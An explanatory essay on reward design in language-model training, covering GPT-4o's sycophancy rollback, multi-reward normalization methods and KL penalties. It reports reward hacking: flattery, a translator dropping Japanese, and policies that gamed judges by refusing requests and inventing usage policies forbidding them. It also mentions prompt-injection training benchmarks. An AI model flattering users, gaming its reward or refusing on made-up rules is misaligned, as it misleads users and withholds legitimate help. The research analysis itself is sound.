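In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company already combined reward signals in training, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update also included changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data.

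Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment is that the combination of changes, rather than the new signal alone, "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, explain what the primary signal measures, or report a training run without the thumbs signal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* states that the company "applied heavier weights" to user satisfaction. This is plausible, but it goes beyond what OpenAI reported, which was a new signal rather than a higher weight on an old one.

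Even with a low weight, the new thumbs signal could have made flattering answers score higher overall. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.3. If a frank answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.8 lower on thumbs, the thumbs signal adds 0.24 in favour of flattery, which outweighs the 0.2 against it, and the objective itself would reward sycophancy. But the frank answer could also have had the higher total reward while the thumbs signal dominated the updates, for instance because it varied more from answer to answer. The published account is consistent with both explanations.

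OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so this one shared some of the new reward's bias. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

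The nearest parallel from 2026 is much less serious. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI's models had started to fill their answers with mentions of goblins and gremlins. The company had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with its own reward signal. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creatures higher. The GPT-4o account has no such direct evidence of what a reward signal favoured. However, this evidence shows one signal overrating a feature, and OpenAI does not describe an imbalance between several signals. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward did not apply. OpenAI attributes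 this to transfer between conditions, probably reinforced by reusing the model's own answers as training data.

### Would better tuning have been enough?

The evidence that an objective itself can favour neglecting penalties or constraints is strongest where researchers could calculate scores. Knox and colleagues show this for collision risk without training any system. Pan and colleagues' experiments show it when a larger network earns more proxy reward and less true reward, because training has then succeeded in finding a policy that the proxy ranks higher. The GPT-4o update may be another case, but only OpenAI can check, by scoring frank and sycophantic answers with the full set of rewards it used.

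Bad tuning explains the failures caused by Pan and colleagues' misweightings, since they knew the right weights and could have restored them. It is a weaker explanation for the car on the ramp. A stopped car doesn't accelerate, so raising the penalty for acceleration would give it no reason to merge. The designers would have to measure commute time instead.

Knox and colleagues asked autonomous-driving researchers how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight groups that answered had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published rewards, and they suspect that tuning had removed them.

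But weights chosen this way suit a particular algorithm and length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward. The Riverraid agent shows why this is risky. Its true reward was still rising early in training, so a designer who judged the weights then would have approved them.

Trained systems also do not always respond to weights as designers expect. *CAREAgent* (2026) trained a language model to generate clinical orders, with weights of 1:3:6 for format, reasoning and answer. Replacing these with either of two alternatives lowered accuracy scores by only about 1 to 4 points. By contrast, *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to produce formal descriptions of business processes, and tripling the weight on correct syntax caused a collapse in which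 most of the output broke the syntax rules. This looks like a failure of learning rather than of the objective, but a designer tuning weights by hand would still run into it.

Some developers have therefore changed the form of the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that learned to exploit the weighted sum of five rewards it was trained on. Verma fixed this by making the other rewards depend on a correct answer. This is one developer's experience with small models, but it suggests that searching indefinitely for better weights may not be worthwhile.

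Tuning also requires measuring what is going wrong. OpenAI might well have found weights for GPT-4o that limited sycophancy, but its launch tests didn't measure sycophancy, and its user trials partly rewarded it. A search guided by those results could easily have produced a similar model. After the rollback, the company began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

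## Why can one term dominate learning when the weights look balanced?

A reward's influence on training depends on both its weight and how much it varies between the outputs that the algorithm compares. With equal weights, a reward that varies a lot can therefore dominate one that barely varies, even if both run from 0 to 1.

### From rewards to advantages

Suppose a language model is learning to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The model samples four translations of one sentence. The training program adds the two scores for each translation, subtracts the group's mean total (1.35) and divides by the standard deviation (0.117).

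| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | −0.15 | −1.28 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.28 | −0.07 | −0.60 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.42 | +0.07 | +0.60 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | +0.15 | +1.28 |

The update makes C and D more probable and A and B less probable, usually alongside a separate KL penalty. The most accurate translation, A, gets the lowest advantage. Accuracy makes up almost half of the average total, but subtracting the mean removes everything the four translations have in common. The remaining differences span a range of 0.10 for accuracy and 0.40 for readability. Adding 10 points to every accuracy score would leave the advantages unchanged.

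Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the ranking but gives every group with any variation the same overall strength, whether its totals differ by 0.01 or by 10.

### Influence follows spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Their Theorem 1 gives this correlation for very large groups:

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σᵢσ)

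Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. The advantage is the total reward shifted and rescaled, which doesn't change its correlation with Rᵢ. The covariance of Rᵢ with the total is the variance of Rᵢ, σᵢ², plus its covariances with the other rewards, Xᵢ. Dividing by σᵢσ gives the formula.

If two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a variance of 1 + 25 = 26 and a standard deviation of about 5.10. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is 1/5.10, or about 0.20, and the second's is 5/5.10, or about 0.98. The first reward therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the advantage (0.20 squared). Since a weight multiplies a reward's standard deviation, the first reward would need five times the weight of the second to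 have the same influence.

Conflict between the rewards makes the imbalance worse. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.5, X₁ is −2.5 and the total's variance is 21, so the first reward's correlation with the advantage is about −0.33. Outputs that do well on the first reward tend to get lower advantages, even though that reward has a positive weight in the sum.

To fix this, Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. With K uncorrelated rewards, each one has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for both rewards in the two-reward example. If the two rewards conflict, with a correlation of −0.5 between them, each still has a positive correlation of 0.5 with the advantage.

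The problem of reward scale is older than language-model training. Ichihara and colleagues cite PopArt, a 2016 method by van Hasselt and colleagues that continually normalizes the values a network learns to predict, so that one algorithm can handle rewards of very different sizes. But rescaling a total does not change each term's share of it, so to balance several rewards, a designer has to rescale each one before adding them up.

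### Translations that were no longer Japanese

A large spread in a reward can come entirely from noise. In one simulation, Ichihara and colleagues let a small network choose between 50 options, each with a fixed average value. Three rewards reflected this value with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1, and the middle one also subtracted a tenth of the noisiest reward. The same option was best on average under all three, so nothing in the objective justified neglecting any of them. GRPO still learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO found a better policy faster.

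Their translation experiment is harder to classify. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy, scored by the learned metric BLEURT, and one for readability, scored by the jReadability formula. GPT-4o-mini then compared the translations with those of the untrained model, and its verdicts were not used in training. The table also shows the sum of the two rewards.

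| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 50.0% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 88.8% |
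| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it produced a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation of the same text scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. Despite being in the wrong language, the English sentence scored only 0.12 lower on accuracy and 0.59 higher on readability.

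Ichihara and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's bias towards rewards with a large spread, and readability did vary more than accuracy throughout training. But GRPO also achieved the highest sum for every model, and the sum was the objective, so the neglect of accuracy was largely a result of the objective itself. The effect of group size supports this reading. When the researchers increased the samples per sentence from two to six, Sarashina's readability under GRPO rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64. If poor learning had caused the neglect, larger groups should have reduced it, because they give better estimates of which outputs score well.

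MO-GRPO works here partly because it changes the objective. In another test, Ichihara and colleagues normalized each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation from older data, which amounts to choosing different weights. This prevented the reward hacking almost as well as MO-GRPO did.

Repairing the readability reward also worked. After Llama was trained with GRPO to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for other languages reduced GRPO's figure to 1.2%. GPT-4o-mini then preferred the GRPO model's outputs to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2% without the penalty. The rate for MO-GRPO was only slightly higher, at 74.0%.

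### Different results, same advantage

Adding rewards before normalizing them also discards information, even when they have the same spread. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the better answer earned one reward. If they are 0 and 2, it earned both. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in size. (Their standard deviation divides by one less than the number of answers. The version in the translation example would give −1 and +1, again in both cases.)

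GDPO normalizes each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, adds the results, and then normalizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts. Before this last step, two responses with total rewards of 0 and 1 get advantages of ±0.71, while totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41, so being better on both rewards now counts twice as much as being better on one.

GDPO does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Suppose the first two of three answers earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues present this as a case that GDPO can separate, but with equal weights its two normalized rewards cancel for each answer, so the advantages are still zero.

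In experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. One of the tasks was tool calling, in which a model must request outside software functions in a set format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

Another task rewarded correct answers to math problems and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. But it had scored 29.8% before this training, and the two larger models also became less accurate on AIME. With both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. It later recovered more of that loss with GDPO.

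Normalizing each reward separately therefore does not remove the advantage of an easy reward. The early focus on length resembles gradient starvation, in which a network that has learned one useful feature gets little signal for learning others.

Lowering the length weight did little to help. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Granting the length reward only for correct answers worked better. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

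### Noise in nearly mastered rewards

Dividing by the spread is useful only if the spread reflects real differences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the reward as

r = f + ε

where f is the answer's true value and ε is noise. Suppose that within a group f has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the noise has one of 0.03. Noise then makes up 90% of the variance, but the group still gets a full-strength update.

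When Li and colleagues removed the division while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on a learned reward, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. Removing it made little difference in mathematics, where a program checked the answers exactly. But when Liu and colleagues removed it for tool calling, the model never learned the format, and 0% of its answers had the correct structure.

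Normalizing each reward separately can magnify noise further, because it also scales up a reward that has almost stopped varying. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that models master different rewards at different times. In its tool-calling run, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and format improved quickly only after that.

Suppose four answers score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on a reward the model has nearly mastered, where the differences are noise. On a reward the model is still learning, they score 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO ranks the first answer highest, with a total of 1.40. Normalizing each reward separately gives the first answer −1.41 + 1.73 = 0.32 and the second 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.83, so noise puts the second answer ahead. He and colleagues show the same reversal in another example.

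Stage-aware weighting (SAW) weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If these four answers were the whole batch, the weights would be about 0.04 and 1.96, which would put the first answer far ahead again. SAW adds less than 3% to training time.

SAW modestly raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's overall tool-calling accuracy, from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. He and colleagues tested it with only two rewards at a time. Adding a constant to a reward also changes its coefficient, because the mean shifts but the standard deviation doesn't.

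Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the average reward itself to judge how much room for improvement remains. They multiply each weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. At γ = 1, a reward that has reached 90% of its range keeps a tenth of its weight. Accuracy was higher than with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, but answers broke the length limit more often in 10 of the 15.

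In a separate comparison on four mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6% with GDPO, 47.4% with SAW and 49.9% with the new method. The difference between SAW and the new method is little more than the variation between training runs. The untrained model scored 47.8% but used more than twice as many tokens as the model trained with either of those two methods.

Wang and colleagues also tested noise directly by setting 30% of the length rewards to zero regardless of the answers' length. GDPO lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness, at least half of what training had added. SAW lost 2.3 points, and the new method with γ = 0.75 lost 2.1. With 10% of the rewards corrupted, none of these methods lost more than 0.4 points. Each result comes from a single run, but the larger losses suggest that a noisy secondary reward can seriously reduce performance on the main one when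 both have equal influence.

### Correlated rewards

Rewards can also overlap. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so rewards that rise and fall together increase GRPO's denominator and make the update smaller. A reward on a large scale can outweigh this effect. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the variance of one makes up 91% of the sum. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, which do not depend on scale.

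CorrGRPO keeps the same numerator, so it scales every advantage in a group by the same positive factor. Hu and colleagues show that the update for each group keeps its direction. In the example, the rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 would still have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. CorrGRPO changes how much each group counts in the batch, but the dominant reward still determines the ranking within the group.

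Hu and colleagues nevertheless report sizeable improvements over GRPO in training agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On AgentDojo, the training environment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 84.4% of tasks under attack, up from 66.9%, though successful attacks rose from 0% to 1.5%. On InjecAgent, which was new to the models, attacks succeeded less often against all three models tested. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate fell from 13.5% to 6.2%.

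Both rewards in this experiment were 0 or 1 and had equal weights, so a difference in numerical range cannot explain the gains. Hu and colleagues suggest that CorrGRPO helps partly by keeping the model's outputs varied for longer, which allows more exploration.

### When equal influence is the wrong target

Giving rewards equal influence can halt training when they conflict. In the translation example at the start, separate normalization gives the four translations advantages between −0.10 and +0.10, because accuracy and readability rank them in opposite orders. Ichihara and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Llama with a learned quality reward, which tends to favour long answers, and a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised the quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.37, while MO-GRPO left them at 5.28 and 0.42. The researchers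 regard staying close to the starting model as the right result here, but a designer who cared more about quality would have gained almost nothing from the training.

They acknowledge that equal weighting is unsuitable when priorities differ, as with safety and style, and suggest applying weights after normalization, which GDPO already allows. The designers still have to choose the weights, but the units of the raw rewards no longer distort them.

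Normalizing each reward separately also removes information about how severe a safety violation is. If one of eight answers breaks a safety rule, its normalized safety reward is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. Ichihara and colleagues count this insensitivity to scale as an advantage, and it is one when the scale is arbitrary. But when a designer has deliberately made a penalty large, normalization undoes that choice.

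Normalization also can't create a signal when all the answers in a group are equally safe. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of breaking the rule, about 92% of groups of eight contain no violation. The safety reward contributes nothing to the advantages in those groups, whatever its weight.

Adding more rewards dilutes safety further. With four uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 0.5 with the advantage. If three of them measure nearly the same quality and the fourth measures safety, the correlations are about 0.95 for each quality reward and 0.32 for safety. The three overlapping rewards act much like a single quality reward with triple the weight.

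Methods that give more weight to unfinished goals can weaken safety once violations become rare. Suppose 99% of answers are safe and 20% solve the task, with each reward either 0 or 1. SAW would give safety about 5% of the total weight. Wang and colleagues' method, at γ = 0.75, would give safety about one twenty-seventh of the task's weight. They point out that their method does not require the policy to preserve what it has learned, and that conflicting updates can lower a reward it has already mastered. Safety would regain weight only after violations had increased.

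An alternative is to keep safety out of the reward sum. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to care for simulated dementia patients. A separate judge checks each conversation for serious violations, such as endorsing something unsafe. If it finds one, the advantage at every turn is set to −λ, however well the conversation scored on everything else. Otherwise, the conversation keeps its usual advantage.

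On the test scenarios, 11.5% of conversations had a violation after training with GRPO and 7.6% with GDPO. Adding only the veto to GDPO reduced the violation rate to 2.8% but lowered the quality-of-care score from 0.74 to 0.72. The full method, which also replaces normalized scores with ranks and rewards each turn that calms the patient, had a violation rate of 2.1% and a quality score of 0.82.

The veto prevents good care from offsetting a violation within the same conversation, but its strength depends on λ. The ordinary advantage is the sum of five rank scores, each between −1 and 1, so it can be as low as −5. Only a λ above 5 guarantees that every conversation with a violation ranks below every clean one. Because λ is fixed, the veto does not get stronger if violations persist.

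## When does a KL penalty fail to hold the reward in check?

The terms in a weighted sum usually score particular things, such as readability or collisions. A KL term penalizes any move away from a reference model, so designers can use it even when they can't list what might go wrong. They hope the proxy reward is fairly accurate for the kinds of answers the reference model gives, because the reward model was trained on similar ones. If so, a policy that stays close to the reference model should avoid answers whose proxy reward is far too high.

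### What a rare exploit costs

For one prompt with possible outputs y, the KL divergence of a policy π from the reference model π_ref is

KL(π‖π_ref) = sum over all y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs the new policy produces, of the logarithm of each output's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives half the time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

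The training objective J(π) is the expected reward minus β times this divergence. To find the best policy, rewrite each reward r(y) as β log e^(r(y)/β). The reward and the penalty then combine into one sum:

J(π) = −β × sum over all y of π(y) × log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)))

The products π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution π*. The objective becomes

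J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and scores 1 point more than every other output, while the others all score the same. Its probability under the best policy is

p = e^c q / (1 − q + e^c q)

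where q is one in a million and c is 1/β. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares ways of improving text-to-image models, uses the same formula to predict how often a trained model will produce a correct image.

| β | Multiplier e^(1/β) | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

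Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns an occasional exploit into a near certainty. If the exploit has a reference probability of one in a million, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. The penalty is then 1.38 points at β = 0.1, which is more than the exploit's reward, but 0.69 points at β = 0.05, which is less. Because the penalty is logarithmic, it would only double for an exploit with a reference probability of one in a trillion. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a designer who rescales the reward also changes the relative strength of the penalty.

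At β = 0.05, the objective favours the exploit, but the formula does not show how quickly training would find it. Unless the policy had already started to move towards the exploit, only one in a hundred runs that each sample 10,000 answers to this prompt would come across it.

The formula would also give the same probabilities if the rare output were a brilliant proof. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this point about training with imperfect checkers: the penalty depends on the policy and the reference model but not on which answers are correct, so it limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

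Some harmful changes incur only a small KL penalty because they affect few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training that rewards an answer for matching the majority of the model's own answers. A model can get this reward by always giving the same final answer, whatever its reasoning. If making a token certain adds 0.69 nats to the KL divergence, changing a three-token answer adds about 2 nats, while also changing 300 tokens of reasoning would bring the total to over 200. The penalty therefore pushes training towards changing only the answer.

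### Measuring overoptimization

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments were too expensive to collect for every experiment, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with those of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used the gold model to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. They then trained policies on the proxy scores and checked the results with the gold model.

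The gold score at first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

gold score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results and the initial policy scores zero. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a = 1 and b = 0.4, for instance, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 nats, and it is back to zero at 148 nats. Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. A larger policy benefited less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

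Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would have. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

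They also advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Best-of-n sampling, an alternative to reinforcement learning, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Picking the best of 60,000 answers moves the output distribution by only about 10 nats, and reinforcement learning needed far more KL for a similar improvement. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL, while other changes use up KL without affecting either score.

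### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model altogether. These methods solve the formula for the best policy for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The term β log Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to people's comparisons of answers. The best-known method that does this is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

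Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods (IPO and SLiC) at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. With all three methods, loosening the penalty raised the win rate up to a point and then lowered it. Under loose penalties, the models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none with IPO.

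A tight KL budget also had a drawback, because changes in a model's output probabilities tracked summary length more closely when the budget or the model was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features that correlate with human approval. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

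### A more recent gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic design with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, and the proxies were smaller Qwen3 models trained to predict its scores from 0 to 9. When the proxy scored without reasoning first, the policies overoptimized as in 2022. Adding a KL penalty did not improve performance, so the researchers left it out by default.

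Policies trained against proxies that reasoned before scoring earned high scores from the gold judge as well as from the proxies. They did this by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. One 8-billion-parameter model used this tactic to win about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A high gold score therefore does not guarantee good answers in any experiment with a gold judge, including the earlier ones.

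### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are extreme enough. They write the proxy reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. What matters is how quickly very large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of exceeding t falls at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails.

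Kwa and colleagues' construction starts with a high threshold t. It raises the combined probability of all outputs with rewards above t to c/t, where c is any chosen gain, and scales down the rest slightly. Each of the favoured outputs is worth more than t, so the expected reward rises by at least about c. The cost is roughly

KL ≈ (c/t) × log((c/t) / reference probability of exceeding t)

Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. The table shows three versions of the construction.

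| Threshold t | Reference probability | New probability | KL in nats | Gain in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 0.013 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00003 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.003 | 150 |

The second row has the same reward gain as the first with a tiny fraction of the KL divergence, and the third has a hundred times the gain with less KL divergence than the first. By going further out in the reward's tail, a policy can reach arbitrarily high reward with KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If V is light-tailed, the average true value stays close to the reference model's, because nearly all outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. No value of β prevents it, because Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite,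 so there is always another policy with a higher total.

If the reward has a light tail, a policy can't raise its average reward with negligible KL divergence by shifting a little probability onto outputs with extreme reward. For example, if the probability that the reward exceeds t is e^(−t), gaining 1 point on average by favoring outputs above t adds about 1 nat of KL divergence, however high t is.

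Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, if V and X are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2, multiplying the probabilities by e^(U/β) raises the average of V by 1/β and the average of X by 4/β. Four fifths of the improvement in the proxy is error, but the true value still rises with every reduction in β, so there is no overoptimization.

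### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were also approximately normal.

Random sampling rarely finds extreme values, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. They therefore found no way to gain a lot of reward with little KL divergence, but they searched only a small part of the possible sequences.

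A light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed too. The assumption that error is independent of true value is less likely to hold. Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall, which the theorem rules out for independent, light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are related, for example because features that inflate the reward model's score also make answers worse. They give a simple case in which the proxy's errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre outputs have any errors. Selecting for very high proxy scores then yields mediocre outputs with large errors, because excellent outputs are much rarer.

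They also caution that training might not find the policies they construct, which are only one family that scores well. They expect that in practice reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together. A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, so a checker that scores every answer 0 or 1 is safe from it. Such a checker is still vulnerable to the one-in-a-million exploit, where the reward was bounded too. Limiting rewards can also cause errors, such as leaving a trading agent with no incentive to avoid very large losses.

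### Penalizing where the policy ends up

When a policy takes many steps, small changes in its actions can add up. Suppose that under the reference policy, the delivery robot has a 0.1% chance at each step of turning into a crowded corridor, where it then stays. A policy that raises this chance to 1% has a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.014 nats per step. But after 100 steps, the robot has a 63% chance of being in the corridor, compared with about 10% under the reference policy.

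In the insulin simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step stayed close to it in its actions but left the patient's typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They therefore propose penalizing changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action.

They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which grows much faster when an output becomes many times more probable. In the exploit example, the square root of χ² is about 1,000 times the exploit's new probability, so with a penalty of λ times this square root, the best policy would avoid the exploit for any λ above about 0.001. A KL penalty needs a β above 0.072 just to keep the exploit's probability below one half. But the chi-squared penalty would suppress a rare good answer just as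 strongly.

The main theorem gives a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. If χ² rises to 9 for the same proxy gain, this lower bound falls to −0.375, so the policy may have become worse. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee such a bound.

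The table shows the median true reward for each penalty at its best coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
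| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

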